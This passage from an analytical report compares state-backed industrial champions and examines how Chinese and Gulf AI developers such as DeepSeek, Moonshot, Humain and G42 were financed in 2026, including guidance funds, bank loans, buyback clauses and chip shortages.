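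| Private rivals | Lost orders, but few closed | Samsung and LG sold their large-panel plants | Lockheed left; McDonnell Douglas merged | Some failed; makers of standard machines won |
| Money recovered | No | Partly, some at a profit | On some models | Very little |

The pattern holds best where the technology is stable. Bulk carriers and tankers had changed little for decades, each generation of LCD plant was a larger version of the last, and an airliner model can sell for 30 years. A firm that started late therefore had time to catch up. BOE was about three years behind LG in 2005, and the LCD market was still there when it caught up. But the computer market changed faster than Bull's rescuers could fund new plans.

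Learning through production helped Airbus, but a firm can gain market share without it. Chinese shipyards did, and Barwick and colleagues found no sign that their costs fell with experience. Learning may matter more for whether a firm can eventually manage with less state support, as Airbus did when governments reduced their share of its development costs.

All four had access to the inputs they needed. Airbus bought American engines, and BOE acquired Korean technology by buying the company that owned it. The cases therefore can't show what happens when a foreign government restricts the most important input, as the United States does with advanced AI chips.

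Domestic competition was neither necessary nor sufficient for state-backed firms to succeed. Airbus succeeded as a single European champion, Bull failed as a single French one, and China had so many competing shipyards that much of their capacity stood idle. However, the OECD's review of earlier research cites a study of Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007, in which industrial policy raised productivity growth when it targeted competitive sectors. Airbus also had to win orders from foreign airlines that had no obligation to buy from it, so it faced strong competition even without a domestic rival.

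Support tied to results worked better than support for firms in trouble. Governments that gave launch aid earned money when the aircraft sold, Hefei planned to sell its shares once the plants were running, and the shipbuilding programme improved when it favoured stronger yards. Bull, by contrast, received money because it was making losses, and the conditions came afterwards. But four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions mattered, because the conditions can combine in 32 ways and Bull differed from the successes in more than one way.

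Frontier AI shares some of these conditions. Developers can learn from training and running large models, and Chinese developers compete fiercely at home. A government could also tie support to results, because tests can show within weeks whether a new model is better than its rivals. But the government would find it harder to cut off a national champion that did badly.

AI differs most from the successes in how quickly its products age. A panel plant that works for ten years still has most of its useful life left when prices recover from a two-year slump. An AI developer that stood still for those two years would have an outdated model and ageing chips. It would have to keep paying for new models throughout the slump just to hold its position, which makes its situation more like Bull's than BOE's. If progress slowed and models became a standard product sold mainly on price, AI would be much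 more like panels and ships.

People also remember Airbus and BOE because they succeeded. If governments backed 20 such companies and four became world leaders, a reader who knew only those four would think the policy nearly always worked. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, in *Industrial Policy*, describe mixed success in European, Japanese, South Korean and Chinese shipbuilding programmes. Chen compares Hefei with Tianjin, which failed to build comparable new industries even though it started with more research and technology. The OECD's database has a similar bias because it selects large firms and so omits those that took subsidies and stayed small. The shipbuilding study has less of this bias because it includes yards that opened with public help and then closed, and it also finds the lowest return.

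## How state-backed AI developers are financed in 2026

Chinese companies that build AI models pay for them mainly with profits, bank loans and share sales, while the Chinese state puts most of its AI money into chips. Gulf governments finance their national developers more directly, but they also own shares in those developers' American competitors.

### What Chinese companies spend and earn

*Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, covers 13 Chinese companies, including the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, three state telecom companies, and the AI model developers Zhipu and MiniMax. Rhodium expects China's capital expenditure on AI to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It estimates American data-centre investment in 2026 at about $800 billion, nearly six times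 the Chinese figure.

*China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (Stan, 2026) reports Rhodium's finding that revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of the year's spending. *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Rhodium's report, puts the combined revenue of all Chinese models at about $10.7 billion a year, a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn between them. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, earns about $4 billion of this, and DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer known for its cheap models, about $0.5 billion. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but takes in less than 1 million yuan a day, or about 0.005 yuan per user.

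The 8% figure makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because companies also earn money from AI without selling models. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% in the second quarter, for example, and the company credited AI with making its advertisements more effective.

The technology groups cover the rest from their other businesses, but that money is running out. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to −16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. That of five large American groups similarly fell from $191 billion to $14 billion, and they raised $163 billion in debt in six months, mostly through long-term bonds.

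Chinese groups borrow from banks instead. 虎嗅网 explains that banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors do and like data centres as collateral. Tencent pays a median of 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans, while the American groups pay an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Some of this difference may be a subsidy, since Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025) found that below-market borrowing is much more common in China than elsewhere. But interest rates in general are lower in China, and most banks would be happy to lend to Tencent.

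Independent developers have little collateral to offer banks, so they sell shares. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They therefore depend on investors' optimism at least as much as OpenAI does. Investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue from models, compared with 34 times for OpenAI. Rhodium thinks further expansion probably depends on the stock market.

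### Where the state puts its money

Much of the Chinese state's investment goes through government guidance funds, which buy shares in industries that officials want to promote. Since 2023, these funds and other state investment companies have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. The government's direct share is about 30% in AI cloud computing, while private investors supply most of the money for models and applications. Rhodium expects even a more aggressive state programme to concentrate on chips rather than on the labs building the most advanced models. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German think tank MERICS, also finds that semiconductors receive the heaviest support.

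Officials have practical reasons to favor hardware over model developers. A server can serve as collateral and counts in the investment statistics, but much of a model developer's value lies in a few hundred researchers who could leave. Domestic chips also have more strategic value than another language model, because the United States can cut off foreign chips, while several private Chinese companies already offer language models.

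This pattern weakens the case that Chinese developers would outlast private rivals, because a government that pays for chips has not agreed to cover the losses of the companies that use them. Chip subsidies can still help developers indirectly. If chips cost 10 billion yuan to make, and the chipmaker sells them for 7 billion while the state covers the difference, developers save 3 billion without receiving a subsidy themselves. But every buyer gets the discount, including those with no state shareholder, and no developer can conclude from it that the state would rescue them.

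### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek long refused outside money and relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside round in June 2026, including about 20 billion from Liang. China's national AI fund also invested. Its stake in DeepSeek was about 0.28%, according to the company register cited in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

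A stock-exchange filing can be used to check what the national fund paid for its 0.28% stake in DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had invested in a fund that paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That price values DeepSeek at 351 billion yuan, so the national fund's stake would have cost about 980 million. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the same figure. The national fund therefore supplied about 2% of the round, using less than 2% of its own 60 billion yuan.

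The national fund can vote its 0.28% stake in DeepSeek, which gives the state a formal vote in the company but not enough to outvote Liang. DeepSeek's other outside investors can't vote because they bought into a partnership that Liang manages. They also accepted a five-year ban on selling, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese ownership records.

State investors contributed much more to DeepSeek's second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, cites a report by The Information that state investors supplied about 27% of the money. According to registry data in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the state telecom company China Mobile and a unit of the broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7%, or roughly 8 billion yuan. The round's investors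 together own 17.3% of DeepSeek, so the state's share of the round is about 4.7% of the company and carries no votes.

The second round still does not look like a rescue. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through and sold shares at about 45% above the June price, even though Chinese AI shares had fallen sharply since then. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each invested more than any state company. 杨 attributes the larger target to the rising price of Nvidia chips and a wish to be safe if an AI bubble burst. A company that expected the state to cover its losses would have less reason to save for a crash.

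State stakes in other Chinese developers are harder to see. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, none of which appears on its share register, because they all invested through other funds. The largest is the national pension fund, with 7.4%, which probably invested for a return. The 18 owners might also struggle to agree on a rescue. Government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu, and Tsinghua University owns another 3.5%.

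### How patient money becomes impatient

Chinese commentators often describe the state as a source of "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait many years for a return. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* quotes one who says that AI needs such capital and that China's policy banks and guidance funds can provide it. But Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed Chinese investors and employees of AI companies. In an August 2026 article for ChinaTalk, she explains how the state's money stops being patient capital by the time it reaches the companies.

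National guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but they seldom choose companies themselves. A national fund typically puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private venture capitalists often run. Local officials strongly influence where the money goes, and they change posts every three to five years. They want results that count towards their next promotion, and often require a company to bring investment back to the local economy.

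Suppose an official who will leave office in four years can support either a robot factory that will employ 300 people within two years or a research team whose new model might be ready in eight. The model may be worth far more to the country, but the official's successor would get the credit. So the official has good reason to choose the factory, even if the national fund's managers would have been willing to wait.

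The venture capitalists are in a hurry too, because Chinese funds have shorter lives than Western ones and it has become harder to sell shares on the stock market. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a clause that forces the company to buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for going public. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is also personally liable.

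If a fund pays 100 million yuan for shares and the clause sets interest at 8% a year, compounded, a company that fails to go public within four years owes the fund 136 million. The shares in effect become a loan that falls due just when the company has failed to raise money on the stock market. Guidance from China's highest court gives investors six months to use the clause, so each has a reason to demand its money before the others do. Wang reports that funds have pursued founders' personal assets and placed founders who could not pay on a national debtor blacklist.

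State money with these conditions may impose a harder budget constraint than ordinary American venture capital, whose investors usually accept that they will lose money on most start-ups. It also discourages slow projects, as small, suspicious lenders do in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. But the conditions harden the budget only if investors enforce them, and a city government that feared a closure could tell its fund to delay enforcement.

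Wang accepts that the system wastes money but argues that wasteful spending can still build an industry. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive complained about the waste of computing power. Many data centres have stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity since the boom. In electric cars, state subsidies helped to launch about 500 ventures between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed once the government began to withdraw the subsidies. The survivors had learned to make cars cheaply, and in 2025 one of them, BYD, sold 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang sees signs of the same pattern in AI, where a price war cut the cost of using Chinese models by more than 90% and pushed developers to look for customers abroad.

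The electric-car example shows that an industry can succeed while most of its companies fail. Four in five ventures closed, and any managers of those ventures who had counted on the state to rescue them were wrong. The example is less relevant to a race to build the most expensive models. If the national AI fund had divided its 60 billion yuan equally among 130 developers, each would have received about 460 million yuan, or less than $70 million. That could have paid for many cheap models but not for a frontier model.

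### Which developers could expect a rescue

Developers' ownership and sources of money suggest which of them have the softest budget constraints. Any ranking on this basis is tentative, because nobody has published evidence of whether their managers expect a bailout.

| Developers | Tie to the state | What pays for their AI work | Likely budget constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf developers, such as Humain and G42 | Sovereign wealth funds or rulers' relatives in control | State funds and foreign partners | Probably the softest, but untested |
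| State telecom companies, such as China Mobile | State ownership | Profits from phone and internet services | Soft for the company, uncertain for its AI work |
| Start-ups with state shareholders, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot | Minority stakes | Share sales | Mostly hard so far |
| Private technology groups, such as Alibaba and Tencent | Loans from state banks | Profits, loans and share sales | Hard while they remain profitable |

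The Chinese government would be unlikely to let a national telephone network close, so China Mobile's managers can reasonably expect a rescue. For now, the company can cover its AI losses with profits from its other businesses. If those losses grew too large, the government could keep the network running and end the AI work.

Among the start-ups, a rescue looks most plausible at StepFun, a Shanghai developer. Several of the city's state investment companies joined StepFun's funding round in January 2026, and the city might not want to lose a well-known local company. But that investment does not commit Shanghai to buying more shares.

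The private technology groups borrow from state banks but do not depend on them to stay in business. Lee reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that Alibaba's net profit fell by 75% in the second quarter and that it then raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares. The groups' budget constraints could soften if they ran into serious trouble. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) found that Chinese banks prefer to fund large, established companies and to delay recognising losses. A bank that had lent heavily to a struggling technology group might extend its loans rather than write them off.

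The Gulf developers have much closer ties to their governments. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain in 2025 to build data centres and Arabic-language models, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Abu Dhabi's G42 and is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A few people in each country could decide to cover a developer's losses without persuading several levels of government. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a single funder with plenty of uncommitted money finds it hardest to refuse a second instalment. Neither government has yet had to choose between rescuing its developer and closing it. The Public Investment Fund has, however, cut other projects that the crown prince promoted.

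Gulf governments can also buy shares in American AI developers instead of funding a national one. MGX, an investment company that G42 and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala founded in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's GIC have also invested in Anthropic, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These American developers are therefore state-backed too, in the loosest sense.

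These investments by Gulf funds could help keep American developers in business if private investors withdrew. UAE investors have already helped lead OpenAI's latest funding round. A government with shares in several foreign developers also loses less by closing its own. If Abu Dhabi could count on access to OpenAI's models, for example, it would gain less strategically by keeping G42 in the race.

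### How far state money would go

China's industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, then worth $8.2 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, or $3.75 billion a month, so the whole fund would last it about two months. The fund also has to divide its money among many companies, working in areas from computing power to self-driving cars.

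The table compares it with other sources of Chinese state money. The amounts cover different periods and purposes, and only a small part of them could go to any one developer.

| State channel | Billions of yuan | Billions of dollars | Months of OpenAI's expected 2026 cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State investors' share of DeepSeek's second round | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| National AI fund | 60 | 8 | 2 |
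| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 | 14 | 4 |
| Third phase of the national chip fund | 344 | 48 | 13 |
| Reported data-centre plan, per year | 400 | 60 | 16 |
| Growth in bank loans to small technology firms, 2024 | 570 | 85 | 23 |

Guidance funds had a total of 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital at the end of 2024, including money not yet paid in. They support many industries besides AI, and nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

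Banks could provide far more. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that small and medium-sized technology firms owed banks 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, 21.2% more than a year earlier. The increase alone was more than nine times the national AI fund.

A loan covers a developer's losses only until the loan falls due. If a developer borrowed 100 billion yuan at the end of every year at 3% interest and repaid nothing, it would owe 531 billion after the fifth loan and about 16 billion a year in interest. Its bank would then have to keep lending or report a huge loss. A Chinese developer's budget constraint could therefore soften most easily through its banks, without any official decision to rescue the developer. But banks have less room to keep lending than their size suggests, because bad loans to other borrowers are rising, as Yap (2026)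 points out in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*.

The largest new proposal is a national network of AI data centres. Lee reports that the authorities have considered spending about 2 trillion yuan on it over five years, or 400 billion yuan a year, but have not settled the details. Adding all 400 billion to what companies already planned for 2026 would raise Chinese capital expenditure on AI to about 1.33 trillion yuan, from a sixth of the American level to a quarter. Some of it, however, would probably replace money the telecom companies would have spent anyway.

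Such a network could still help developers substantially, since computing power is one of their largest costs. If the state charged them less than the network cost to run, it would be covering their losses without giving them cash. China could also afford a bigger programme, since AI will account for only 1.5–2% of the country's total investment even in 2027.

### Why money cannot replace scarce chips

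Even a government that can print money or raise taxes cannot make another country sell it chips. More money would not have helped Tencent much in 2025, for example. Rhodium Group reports that the company's capital expenditure fell that year because it had trouble getting AI chips.

According to the full version of Stan's article, *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, sellers on a Chinese second-hand marketplace ask nearly $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price. At these prices, $1 billion buys about 330 servers in China and 2,700 in the United States. The Chinese figure is a grey-market asking price, so most Chinese computing power probably costs much less.

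Extra money also raises the price when supply is fixed. Suppose 1,000 servers reach China in a year and buyers have $3 billion to spend on them, so each server costs $3 million. If the state gives the buyers another $3 billion, each server costs $6 million and the country still gets 1,000. A state-backed developer could get more of them, but only by outbidding other Chinese companies, which might be better at using them.

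In leaked remarks to investors, Liang described shortages of both money and chips. "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now," he said. 虎嗅网, which published a transcript, dates the meeting to 20 May 2026 and warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. DeepSeek has since raised about $23 billion, so it may now be able to afford larger models, but money alone could not fix the chip shortage Liang described. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of the computing power of its American rivals, and that production capacity was the bottleneck for Chinese chips.

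Huawei had supplied DeepSeek with 16,000 of its 950 chips. Liang said four of them matched one Nvidia GB300, so the supply was equivalent to about 4,000 GB300s. In November 2025 the American government had approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42. The Gulf developers can therefore turn money into computing power more easily than DeepSeek can, but only while the American government allows the exports, however soft their budget constraints are at home.

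State money may eventually relieve the chip shortage. China's national chip fund has raised 687 billion yuan in three phases, and its investments include SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. Rhodium reports that SMIC supplied more chips in 2026 and that access to Nvidia's H200 chips seemed to be getting easier. In November, however, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Until domestic supply catches up, it probably makes sense for the government to spend on chip factories rather than on developers that cannot get enough chips.

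Researchers disagree about what will limit Chinese developers after that. Logan Wright, a co-author of Rhodium's report, told the *New York Times* that financing would probably matter more than chips in the long run. Wang thinks Chinese companies depend more on finding customers abroad than on funding. The two views overlap, because a developer with more foreign customers would need less outside money.

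### What would show that a developer's budget is soft

Repeated overruns without a change of managers would be a strong sign of a soft budget constraint, but they could take years to appear. Observers could learn something sooner from how state funds treat buyback clauses. If a start-up missed its deadline for going public, and its private investors demanded their money while state funds agreed to wait, the state would be treating the company more gently than the market did. If state funds waived the clause for company after company, founders would learn to ignore it.

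Another test will come when DeepSeek or one of its rivals next needs money in a weak market. State companies bought DeepSeek's shares in October alongside eager private investors. If state companies bought at the same valuation after private investors had refused, and did so again a year later, the purchases would look like rescues.

Leases and loans could hide support for longer. According to 虎嗅网, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in China in the first half of 2026 included finance leases, in which a leasing company buys equipment and the user pays for it over time. Chips lose value quickly, so a lender that kept valuing three-year-old chips at their original price would in effect be refinancing a loss. But at least one company faced a hard budget constraint. It had used such leases to buy AI chips in Sichuan and went bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies lost money.

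DeepSeek's own spending plans would be even more informative. Liang told investors in May that $1 billion a year in revenue would cover all its costs, including research. At that rate, the $23 billion it has raised would last more than 20 years without any revenue, but at $10 billion a year it would last just over two. If its internal budgets relied on state money that nobody had promised after the money ran out, its managers would be planning on a rescue.

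The most useful evidence about Humain and G42 would be what their governments do after a failure. If Humain fell far behind and the Public Investment Fund gave it more money on the same terms, its managers could reasonably conclude that performance did not matter much. If the fund instead moved Humain's data centres to another company, or rented them to an American developer, Saudi Arabia would keep its computing power, but Humain would have to shrink or close.
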